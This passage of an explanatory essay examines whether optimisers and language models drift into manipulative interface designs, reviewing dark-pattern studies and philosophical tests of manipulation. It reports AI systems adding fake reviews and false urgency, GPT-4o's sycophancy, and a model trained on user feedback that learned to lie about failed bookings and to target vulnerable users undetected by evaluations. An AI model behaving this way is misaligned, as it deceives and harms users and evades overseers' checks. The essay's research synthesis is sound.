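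Later cancellations help to distinguish sign-ups people intended from those they didn't. Take the two sign-up pages from the start, where page A produced 500 sign-ups and page B 600. Suppose that within a month 25 people from page A and 150 from page B cancel and say they never meant to join. Without them, page A has 475 sign-ups and page B has 450, so page A does better. To make this comparison, the company has to wait a month and add a short question to the cancellation form. The comparison still misses people who regret signing up but never get round to cancelling, which is another reason why cancelling has to be easy.

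### Does a longer test solve the problem?

Defenders of testing have a good reply to much of this: a company that annoys its users will eventually lose money. On this view, the problem is that tests are too short, and longer ones would bring the company's interests back in line with its users' interests.

The best-known evidence is *Focusing on the Long-term*, a 2015 paper by Google employees Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang about the number and quality of adverts on Google's search pages. More adverts bring in more money at first, but people who see poor ones learn to ignore adverts in general. To measure this, the team showed two groups different adverts for a long period and then showed both the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned. The results led Google to halve the number of adverts on mobile searches, because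 the team estimated that, in the long run, users' better response to adverts would more than make up for the lost revenue.

Facebook's analytics team described a similar reversal in 2022. The company sent some users far fewer notifications, keeping those most likely to interest them. Satisfaction rose but visits fell. The team left the test running, and over about a year the visits recovered and sending fewer notifications ultimately increased use of the app.

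These are companies' accounts of their own successes, and a company has little reason to publish a long test showing that annoying its users was good for business. They do show that a short test can get even the direction of an effect wrong. That matters for automated systems, which tend to work quickly. Kuaishou's system for tuning product recommendations went through five rounds in eight days. At that pace, it would have rejected Facebook's notification change long before the benefit appeared.

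However, a longer test reveals only the problems that users notice and act on. People found the adverts and notifications annoying and ignored them. The gamblers at Caesars didn't notice that the slot machines were keeping more of their money, so a longer test would have shown the same profit. Longer tests also favour designs that build habits, like the short clips in the earlier news app example.

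### Measurements that would settle it

Surveys and interface tests can both help to separate interesting content from moreish content. Raghavan suggests switching autoplay off as one such test. If people then watch much less of one kind of video and about as much of another, they were probably watching the first kind because of system 1.

To judge a metric as a whole, a company would need to compare it with users' welfare across many experiments. For each of, say, 50 past changes, it could measure the effect on engagement and on something closer to welfare, such as whether people would choose the new version after trying both, or would pay to limit their use of it. If the two rise together, engagement is a fair proxy for welfare in that product, but if they are unrelated, raising engagement does not reliably help users. The result could easily differ between products, such as a map and a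 video feed.

The obstacle is the number of people a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, it needs roughly 15.7/d² people in each group. Allcott and colleagues found an effect of 0.09, which requires about 1,900 people per group. A single interface change will usually have a much smaller effect, and an effect of 0.01 requires 157,000 people per group, all of whom have to answer a survey. Few university researchers could run even one test of that size.

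A cheaper method is to test many changes together. The company keeps a random group of users on the current version, lets the optimiser change the product for everyone else, and asks both groups a year later how they are doing and whether they are spending their time as they would like. It should also ask both groups the same questions at the start, because users may come to approve of a product that has changed their tastes. The comparison wouldn't identify which change caused any harm, but it would show whether a year of rising metrics had left users better off.

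## Whether optimisers arrive at manipulative designs that nobody asked for

A company can end up with a manipulative page even if nobody there wanted one. Suppose a subscription service gives an optimiser three cancellation pages and tells it only to reduce churn. One page lets subscribers cancel in one click, another offers a discount first, and the last spreads the process over six screens. The company shows each version to 100 subscribers, counts how many are still paying a month later, and surveys those people on whether they had still wanted to leave.

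| Cancellation page | Kept | Still wanted to leave | Stayed willingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Discount offer | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Six screens | 45 | 35 | 10 |

An optimiser given only the "kept" column picks the six screens. The discount is better at getting people to stay willingly, but the churn figure doesn't measure willingness.

Giving the optimiser the survey results helps only if they carry enough weight in its score. If the company subtracts a penalty λ for each person kept against their will, much as Kuaishou's scoring formula does when a guardrail metric falls, the six screens score 45 − 35λ and the discount scores 20 − 5λ. The six screens therefore score higher until λ reaches about 0.83. With λ at 0.5, the optimiser would still choose them and keep 35 people against their will.

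An optimiser can arrive at a manipulative design without intending to deceive anyone, but only if manipulative pages raise the metric and a person or program writes one. There is decent evidence for both conditions, though it comes from separate studies.

### Manipulative designs work, and mild ones go unnoticed

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how much manipulative designs can change what people do. They surveyed nearly 2,000 American adults about privacy and then offered them a data protection plan that would be free at first and cost money later. Participants didn't know the plan was fictitious.

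The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as an accept button marked "recommended" and no plain way to decline on the first screen. A third group saw aggressive ones, and had to go through several screens about identity theft if they tried to decline. In the control group 11.3% signed up, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group.

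Only the aggressive version provoked a backlash, which is a problem for anyone relying on complaints as a safeguard. An optimiser that had to keep complaints down would probably drop the aggressive design and keep the mild one, which still more than doubled sign-ups. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild version.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics one at a time. Hiding information, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in users' way worked best, while loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked less well. An optimiser would therefore keep only the manipulative designs that improved the metric it was optimising.

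Nobody in these experiments paid for anything, so the exact rates may differ at a real checkout. The effect would probably be in the same direction, since Amazon's long Prime cancellation process reportedly reduced cancellations too.

### What ChatGPT added to a shoe shop

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, looked at whether ChatGPT would write a manipulative web page without being told to. They hired people online to build a page for an imaginary shoe shop, either a product catalogue or a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant asked ChatGPT for a first version, then twice asked for changes to increase sales or sign-ups.

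Participants had to state the goal and leave the design to ChatGPT. The researchers excluded any session in which someone named a specific element, such as a button, told ChatGPT to enlarge or highlight something, or used words like "force". They also excluded incomplete and unusable submissions, leaving 20 of the 50 sessions. Several researchers then worked together to label the dark patterns in the pages, using a catalogue by Gray and colleagues that sorts them by strategy.

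Six of the 20 first versions contained a dark pattern. After the two rounds of changes, all 20 did, with an average of five per page and a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts not based on a real earlier price, visual tricks that made one option stand out, invented customer reviews and limited-time offers. The worst feature of one page's first version was a bouncing banner. Two rounds later, the page had fake testimonials, warnings about low stock, and a comparison table that gave a price for the shop's own shoe but only a vague range for its rivals.

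ChatGPT gave almost no warnings. It once advised care with a pre-ticked newsletter box, but only "to avoid negative reactions". In another session it suggested offering loyalty points "even if imaginary for now". Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied with their page, and only four raised moral objections when the researchers asked. Most participants accepted, however, that whoever wrote the prompts would be responsible for the consequences.

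Some of these findings are weaker evidence of manipulation than they appear. An imaginary shop has no real reviews, so any review on the page had to be made up, and a developer might well replace it before launch. Placing the shop's own product first on the page also counted as a dark pattern, which seems too strict. And a request to make people "more tempted" to sign up was treated as neutral, although it is at least a hint to use manipulative designs.

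The study also had no comparison group that asked for two rounds of some other improvement, such as a faster page. The pages grew as participants revised them, and a longer page has more room for dark patterns, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the sales goal.

Krauß and colleagues also gave five of the participants' sets of prompts to two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six dark patterns per page and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced zero to two, though Gemini sometimes described changes without making them. Five sets are too few to rank the models.

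### A thousand shop components

In a larger study, *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the goal. They had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) write 15 common components of an online shop, such as a search panel, a basket and a membership cancellation page. Each model wrote each component six times under each of three instructions, for a total of 1,080 components.

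None of the three instructions mentioned deception. The first did not mention anyone's interests. The second listed nine business goals, including more revenue, more time on the site and fewer abandoned baskets. The third listed seven usability principles, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks.

The models also had to explain why the component looked as it did, what would make it appear and what users could do with it. Four people with interaction design backgrounds labelled the results using the same catalogue as the shoe shop study. They disagreed a lot at first, so they wrote a handbook with tighter definitions and counted a pattern only if at least two of them had spotted it. Their agreement averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

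Overall, 55.8% of the components contained at least one deceptive design.

| Instruction | Components with a deceptive design | Deceptive designs in total |
|---|---|---|
| No interest mentioned | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business goals | 68.3% | 504 |
| Usability principles | 46.7% | 263 |

The business goals, an ordinary list of commercial targets of the kind a company might give an optimiser, clearly pushed models further towards deceptive designs. The usability principles had an effect small enough to be due to chance. Even when nobody had mentioned sales, more than half the components contained a deceptive design.

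The rates varied widely between parts of the shop. Every banner advertising deals contained a deceptive design, as did 81.9% of the membership cancellation pages, but only 5.6% of the search panels did. Many cancellation pages created a sense of loss by listing the benefits the customer would give up or warning that a promotional price might never come back. The worst offered only a "Pause Membership" button, with no way to cancel. Automating the design of a search panel is therefore much less risky for a company than automating the design of a cancellation page.

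The annotators counted some fairly mild techniques as "deceptive design". The most common type, using colour to steer people, made up about a fifth of everything they found. A bright red button could count if the model had explained that red creates urgency. Asking the models for explanations helped the annotators find problems they couldn't see on the page, such as a sign-up form that appears uninvited and won't close. But it also meant that two identical buttons could get different labels if the models explained them differently. The headline figure is therefore better evidence that models readily use persuasive tricks than that half of their pages would fool anyone.

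A stricter count is more useful here. Chen and colleagues found 31 cases of a pattern they call "no way back", such as a basket from which customers can't remove items. That is about 3% of the components. Suppose an optimiser generates 100 variants of a page and each has a 3% chance of trapping people in this way. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If trapping people raises the metric, the test will then favour that variant, so the model doesn't need much of a leaning towards manipulation.

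The problem is hard to solve with a better prompt, for the same reason. In a follow-up with two of the models and six of the components, Chen and colleagues tried telling the models to avoid manipulation, giving them a definition of it, and listing human values such as trust and autonomy. The share of components with a deceptive design fell from 54.2% to 48.6%, 45.8% and 38.9% respectively, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Even if the drop to 38.9% is real, an optimiser would still have many deceptive designs to choose from.

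### Are the models worse than people?

Neither Krauß and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues gave human designers the same tasks, so these rates don't show whether the models produce manipulative designs more often than people do. A human told to maximise revenue and minimise abandoned baskets might do no better. A 2019 study by Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on only about 11% of 11,000 shopping sites, far below the models' rates, but that figure was a minimum because the study used software that searched the text of each page and would have missed a manipulative colour scheme.

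The types of dark pattern also differ. In Mathur and colleagues' data, 91% relied on social pressure, such as claims that stock was running out, while 63% of those in the generated components manipulated the page's layout or appearance. Some of this difference must also come from the method, since software that reads text easily finds "only 2 left" but tends to miss a faint decline button.

The tested models are also getting old. *Deception at Scale* appeared in April 2026 but tested four models that were leaders in early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either audit on the models companies were using by late 2026. Newer models may follow instructions about honesty more closely, or they may be better at finding what sells, and the existing results don't show which effect is larger.

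### Claims that run ahead of the data

*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) describes how software could learn to prompt people when they are tired or distracted, change its tone when they sound frustrated, and invent low-stock warnings because they increase sales. All of this is plausible, and some of it follows from how a contextual bandit works. But the paper gives no measurements of how often this happens, and its main example is an upgrade screen that labels one plan "Best Value", a practice that predates AI.

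Pandey measures how well a tool detects dark patterns. In a test on 2,100 web pages, half of which contained dark patterns, 91% of the pages the tool flagged did contain them, and it caught 88% of the pages that did. These results don't show that AI produced the dark patterns it found, let alone that they emerged from optimisation.

Li and colleagues at Shopify were more careful to label their concern as a risk. They warn that automated interface optimisation could reinforce deceptive designs that raise short-term sales at users' expense, and they want anyone deploying their system to give it explicit limits that protect users as well as a sales target. They didn't test whether the problem arises, and simulated shoppers can't show whether real customers would later regret their purchases.

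### When the interface is a conversation

A chatbot has few buttons, so its interface is mostly what it says. The best-documented case of a real product changing in a way its makers didn't want involves a chatbot.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged this behaviour.

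The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' unease. It started withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished, and later said that it would block launches over concerns like these even when A/B tests looked good.

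This is close to the cancellation example. A company chose a reasonable proxy, users responded well to it, and the result was something the company had said it didn't want. People chose the reward and approved the launch, so the optimiser wasn't acting alone. OpenAI also called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. But the A/B test is important because it could have exposed the problem, and its results favoured the problem instead.

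### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had run a more extreme version of this experiment a few months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small model that Meta had developed and trained to be safe, let it talk to simulated users, retrained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process.

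In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, and they couldn't see what the software had done, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, people told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. It learned to encourage them. Both behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

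Not everyone would reward a therapist for bad advice, so the team tested a case where only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible answers. It did this even when the background information didn't describe those users as gullible.

Targeting like this is hard to catch. If a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users and a reviewer reads 20 conversations at random, the chance of seeing no manipulation is 0.98²⁰, or about two-thirds. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the targeting either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored much the same as before its training.

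The obvious fixes were unreliable. When Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but started to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter had blocked one way of avoiding a bad rating, and the chatbot learned another that the filter didn't detect.

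None of these experiments involved real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback isn't representative of most people. As with the simulated recommenders that learned to shift people's tastes, the researchers built the weakness into the users before the software found it. The 2% result matters most for interfaces. An optimiser could in principle do the same with a cancellation page, showing one click to people who would complain and six screens to people who tend to give up, though nobody has shown this happening.

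### Companion apps and the long goodbye

In companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, the equivalent of the cancellation page appears when the user says goodbye.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells from users. Roughly 40% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the person talking. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret or a photo, and some carried on as if the user needed permission to go. One of the six apps used none of these tactics, so the technology doesn't make them unavoidable.

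The team then ran experiments in which about 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot and got either a neutral or a manipulative reply when they said goodbye. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Enjoyment didn't explain the increase. People stayed because they were curious about what the chatbot had hinted at, or because they were angry and wanted to tell it off.

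People who noticed the tactics said they were more likely to leave the app and criticise it, especially when the chatbot had been needy or controlling. A test that ran for months might therefore eliminate the neediest replies, but a gentle tactic that made people curious would be more likely to survive. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, too, the mild design avoided the backlash.

The study can't show where the tactics came from. A company might have written them into the chatbot's instructions, the chatbot might have learned them from training on engagement data, or the model might have picked them up from fiction, in which lovers seldom part with a simple goodbye. Only training on engagement data would be a case of an optimiser arriving at manipulation by itself.

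### Would users notice?

An optimiser would learn to avoid manipulation if people reliably spotted it and left. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven conversations, each with two possible chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily objected to replies that claimed false authority, pushed a product or pried into their private lives. They often missed flattery and excessive politeness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour.

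Most participants resisted the tactics they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred them because the tactics felt comforting, convenient or fun. The study had only 34 people, who read prepared examples, so it can't show how common either reaction is. But it suggests that user ratings are least likely to discourage flattery, the kind of manipulation they helped to produce in GPT-4o, because many people don't mind it.

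More recent figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The figures don't show whether user feedback contributed to the sycophancy, but they do show that the rate can be low overall and much higher in the conversations where people may be most open to influence.

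### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a study in which an optimiser wrote its own interface variants and tested them on real users for months while independent reviewers checked the variants. The audits of AI-written pages end before any customer sees the pages. The published results from the automated systems at YouTube and Kuaishou are about changes in metrics. Those systems also mostly adjust what users see in a feed, not the screens where users agree to things or try to leave.

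Such a study wouldn't need new technology. The company would save every variant and record how many people saw it. Annotators who didn't know the scores would label the manipulative ones, and the company would survey customers about whether they had meant to do what they did. It would then compare the share of variants that were manipulative with the share of visitors who saw one. If 3% of the variants were manipulative but 20% of visitors saw one, the optimiser would be selecting for manipulation. If the two shares were about the same, the language model would be the main problem, and the testing wouldn't be making it worse.

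Companies that run optimisers already have the variants and the traffic figures, so they would only have to add the labelling and the survey. Outsiders can't do this for them because they don't have the full set of variants.

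## Where usability improvement ends and manipulation begins

Anyone who wants to call an optimiser's variants manipulative has to choose among many definitions. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) collected 19 definitions of a dark pattern from academic papers, legislation and regulators' reports. Ten didn't mention any benefit to the company or harm to the user, and eight didn't mention the designer. The term seems to cover several related concerns that have no single feature in common.

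*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes dark patterns as designs that covertly or overtly make people do things they would not otherwise do. This definition is too broad, because it would include a shorter checkout form. Whether a design is manipulative depends on how it changes behaviour, and people have proposed several ways to tell acceptable methods from manipulative ones.

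### Deception

The simplest test is whether a design gives people a false belief, through a lie, a misleading statement or an omission. If someone buys a coat because a timer is running out, but the price never changes, they have made a different decision from the one they think they made. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer cite a survey of shopping sites in which over 40% of the countdown timers restarted when they reached zero or had no effect on the offer. This test is also fairly easy to apply, because whether a deadline is real is a question of fact.

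Deception is a good reason to reject a design, but being truthful isn't enough to make one acceptable. Many of the designs people object to are truthful. The clothing brand Savage X Fenty let customers join its membership scheme online but made them phone to cancel. Instacart, a grocery delivery app, kept beeping its workers' phones until they accepted lower-paying jobs. True statements can also mislead people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes.

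### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Shoppers can discount a salesman's compliments if they know he earns commission, but they can't do this with a covert influence, and they feel tricked if they discover it later.

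The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. He borrows the example of a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. The guilt trip is obvious, but she still cancels her visit. The companion chatbots that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye also did so openly.

Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the influence. That explanation doesn't fit another of Klenk's examples, in which a worker tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that she will lose a promotion. He makes no secret of what he is doing or why, yet it still seems manipulative.

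Hidden influence can be harmless, as when an online shop sells more because its pages load faster. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation excludes such cases because it also requires the influence to exploit a weakness.

### Exploiting a weakness

Some weaknesses are common to most people, such as the tendency to keep a preselected option, while others are personal, such as debt or loneliness. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose adverts appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. Susser and colleagues would condemn the timing even if the adverts were accurate and the treatment useful.

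Good designs can be hard to distinguish from manipulative ones because they rely on the same weaknesses. Employers who enrol staff in a pension by default are counting on inertia, and few savers complain. Sometimes no neutral presentation is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Some defenders of nudges argue that because a surgeon has to use one wording or the other, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulative.

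That defence is weaker than it looks, because the surgeon could give both figures.

Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct one. They approve of nutrition labels, which help people think, but find it plausible that a cafeteria is being manipulative when it puts healthy food at eye level. In their view manipulation always does some harm to a person's autonomy, but a large enough benefit can outweigh that harm, so they don't conclude that the cafeteria must stop.

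### Endorsement on reflection

Another test is whether users would still be content with a design if they understood how it influenced them. Calvo, Peters and colleagues, in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, take this idea from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. Under this theory, an action is autonomous if the person endorses it, or would do so. People can therefore hand over control and remain autonomous, as drivers do when they let a phone choose the route.

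This explains why default pensions seem acceptable, since most savers would probably be glad of the help. It also suggests that a company can measure what users want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposes asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it.

However, people may approve of being manipulated. If a doctor invents an alarming scan result and a smoker quits, the smoker may be grateful when he learns the truth, but the doctor still manipulated him. Users may also approve of a habit because the app has changed what they want. The test can also be too strict if users judge the outcome instead of the method. Few people would endorse a price rise, but a company doesn't manipulate anyone by announcing one openly.

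Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics need evidence before they claim that a manipulative design has reduced anyone's autonomy. If that is right, a survey of what users endorse is good evidence about those users' autonomy but only indirect evidence of manipulation.

### Nudge, sludge and the way out

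Thaler and Sunstein's nudges leave people free to choose differently. The two have since condemned what they call "sludge", excessive or unjustified friction such as a cancellation process spread over six screens. Sludge takes people's time or money and may keep them from things they need.

One test for manipulation is whether leaving is as easy as joining, or refusing as easy as accepting. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer call a design that fails this test "asymmetric". They give the example of a cookie banner on the news site HuffPost that took one click to accept but put the option to refuse behind seven screens. *Towards an Understanding of Dark Pattern Privacy Harms* (2021) proposes measuring how dark a pattern is by the effort a person needs to avoid it. That makes this test the easiest to quantify.

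Users don't always want every choice to take equal effort. A photo app that asks twice before deleting ten years of pictures makes leaving harder than joining, but most people would be glad of the extra step. In the American experiment on social media use, most participants chose time limits that they usually couldn't override on the spot. Thaler and Sunstein allow for this by objecting only to friction that is excessive or unjustified, but someone has to decide what is justified. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer point out that nudges and sludges are tools, and that the distinction doesn't establish which goals are worth pursuing. An easy exit doesn't guarantee a good design either, since a gambler can walk away from a slot machine at any time.

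### Whose goal the design serves

A usability improvement normally helps people do what they came to do, and the company gains because they succeed. On this test, a design becomes suspect when the company gains by harming the user. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer count lost money, lost privacy and wasted attention as harms.

An openly labelled advert for a premium plan serves the company and annoys the user, but it isn't manipulative. The fake countdown is manipulative even if it hurries someone into buying a coat they go on to love. The test also leaves out effects on other people. A game that rewards players for inviting friends may suit the players while filling their friends' inboxes.

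The user's goal can also be hard to identify. Someone watching videos at midnight may want both to relax and to be awake at six. Preferences vary between people and change over time, and all marketing tries to shape them, so Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer see no obvious baseline for deciding when a design has made someone worse off.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional. A bandit algorithm can settle on a six-screen cancellation process using only a record of which versions kept the most subscribers. If nobody at the company wanted that process, it isn't clear that any manipulation has taken place under this definition.

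Calvo and colleagues think an algorithm's "intention" is easier to establish than a person's, because someone has to write down its goal. But a goal such as "reduce churn" specifies only a result, and people object to the method used to achieve it.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger break the problem into four parts:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing people would raise the system's score.
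- **Intent:** whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the influence.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves people worse off.

They use "intent" without implying that software has a mind. One definition they discuss, by Ashton, requires that the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The bandit roughly meets all four conditions when the result is keeping subscribers. It has other pages to choose from, records who stays, estimates that six screens will keep more people, and scores higher when they stay. But it has no measure of confusion, so on this definition it can't intend to confuse anyone. A language-model agent that writes "extra steps will make people give up" before it builds the page comes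 much closer.

Leaving intent out of the definition creates a different problem, because accidents can then count as manipulation. While exploring, a bandit algorithm might show a manipulative page to three people and never use it again, which looks more like an accident than manipulation. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives a human example, in which somebody triggers a man called Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive an old relationship. The desire bypasses Daniel's judgement, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

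Unlike the person who set Daniel off, an optimiser that settles on a page keeps using it because of its effect. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on influence that is non-accidental, whether or not anyone intended it, which seems the right distinction for optimisers. The six screens' effect on subscribers is non-accidental because the bandit would drop the screens if they stopped keeping people.

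One alternative is to judge designs by their effects. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) counts a design feature as harmful if it has a negative impact, whatever the designer meant, partly because designers' intentions are hard to discern. The approach suits software that has no designer in the usual sense, but somebody still has to decide which effects are harmful. Changing a user's beliefs, for example, can be the purpose of the software, as when it picks the order of a pupil's maths exercises. Judging by effects can also mean blaming a company for harm it could not have foreseen.

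Klenk instead calls manipulation "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he replaces that term with "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas manipulators often plan with great care. They are indifferent to whether their influence gives the other person good reasons. For example, someone who shares fake news to fit in with a group picks the story that will impress the group.

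An optimiser that pursues only a metric takes no account of how its designs influence users. It would pick a shorter checkout form or a six-screen cancellation page, whichever scored best. Indifference therefore can't distinguish the good page from the bad one, but it does help in judging the company. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that tells software to reduce churn and never looks at how it does so is reckless in this sense, even if everyone there would have been horrified by the six-screen page.

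A company should remove a page that traps people, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Whether the company was also negligent, and so deserves blame, depends on what it did to prevent or find such pages.

### Six designs put to the tests

The table applies the tests to six familiar designs, each in an ordinary, honest form. A "yes" counts in the design's favour. The streak belongs to a language-learning app. The discount is genuine, and a subscriber who is cancelling can refuse it with one click and finish. The notification advertises a shop whose software has learned when a user tends to feel low.

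| Design | Honest | Open | Exploits no weakness | User would endorse it | As easy to leave | Serves user's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter checkout form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| One-click purchase | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Autoplay | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | No | Depends |
| Language-learning streak | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | No | Depends |
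| Discount on cancelling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost | Depends |
| Notification timed to low mood | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

All six pass the honesty test, so a company that checked only for lies would approve every one of them.

The shorter form does well except on ease of leaving. Making purchases quicker without making returns quicker widens the gap in effort between them, so a strict rule of equal effort would count a real improvement against the company. Shortening the form by leaving out the delivery charge, however, would not be a real improvement.

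One-click purchase removes steps too, and many customers like it. Ibrahim and colleagues' review of harmful designs includes "seamless" ones, which make a product effortless to use but also encourage impulsive use. Whether removing a step harms customers depends largely on what the step did for them. Retyping an address doesn't help them, but a page showing the total gives them a last chance to reconsider. A button that cancels the order just as quickly would restore some of that chance.

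Autoplay and the streak are both in plain view, but they rely on inertia and the dislike of losing something. People who regard manipulation as hidden influence would therefore not call either design manipulative, but people who worry about the exploitation of weaknesses would question both. Users also disagree about them, and one learner may be grateful for a streak that gets her to practise while another resents it.

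Uber used a similar technique on its drivers, reminding them how close they were to an earnings goal when they tried to close the app. A streak and an earnings reminder both work by making people reluctant to stop short of a target. The streak is easier to justify because the learner wants to learn the language, whereas a driver closing the app has already decided to stop work.

The discount offer adds a click to cancelling, so it narrowly fails a strict test of equal effort, but it gives subscribers something they can weigh up. It becomes a problem if an optimiser learns to show it only to people who are predicted to leave, because loyal customers would then pay more without knowing it. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer call this "disparate treatment", and a reviewer who looked only at the discount page would miss it.

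The low-mood notification is the clearest case of manipulation, although its text could be accurate and users could switch it off. *Manipulation* (Stahl, 2023) describes a similar idea in marketing. A 2013 study of "prime vulnerability moments" found that American women felt least attractive on Mondays and suggested building marketing strategies around such findings. Stahl allows that such timing could do some good, since a tired person might benefit from a suggestion about wellbeing.

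The same timing would be acceptable in a mental health app if the user had asked it to check on her when she seemed low, much like the fitness tracker that reminds people of a bedtime they have chosen. Whether a design is manipulative therefore depends on more than its mechanism.

The best test for these cases is whether users would endorse the design on reflection. It distinguishes the health app from the shop, and it allows a streak to be good for one person and bad for another. It has to be used with the honesty test, because people can be grateful for a lie, and it works only if the company asks users or has good evidence of what they would say.

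### Good for the task, bad for the evening

One user can also give different answers about the same feature, depending on whether she is thinking about the next five minutes or the past year. Calvo and colleagues deal with this through METUX, short for "Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience", a model that separates six levels at which technology can support or frustrate people's psychological needs. Here is how it might apply to someone with a 200-day streak in Spanish:

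| Level | What it covers | The streak |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Why someone starts using the product | She chose the app freely |
| Interface | Buttons, menus and settings | The counter is clear |
| Task | A single activity | It helps her finish a five-minute lesson |
| Behaviour | The wider activity | She practises more often, but picks easy lessons |
| Life | Her life as a whole | She leaves her sister's wedding party at 11.50pm to save the streak |
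| Society | Effects on other people | Friends start comparing streaks and feel they have to keep up |

A learning app's streak supports a user's autonomy when it prompts her to start a lesson she wants to do, but undermines it when it prompts her to leave a party for one she doesn't. A single verdict on whether the streak is manipulative would miss this difference.

There is some evidence that such splits occur. Calvo and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Kerner and Goodyear in which adolescents wore fitness trackers for eight weeks. By the end, the participants felt less that they were exercising for their own reasons. Focus groups suggested that the trackers had motivated them briefly, through competition, guilt and internal pressure. Streaks can create similar pressures, though a study of teenagers and exercise can't show how often this happens to adults learning Spanish.

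A feature can also work well for a single task but disrupt the activity that task belongs to. Calvo and colleagues give the example of a student watching a lecture on YouTube who notices a recommended video. He clicks on it freely, but may then forget that he had sat down to study.

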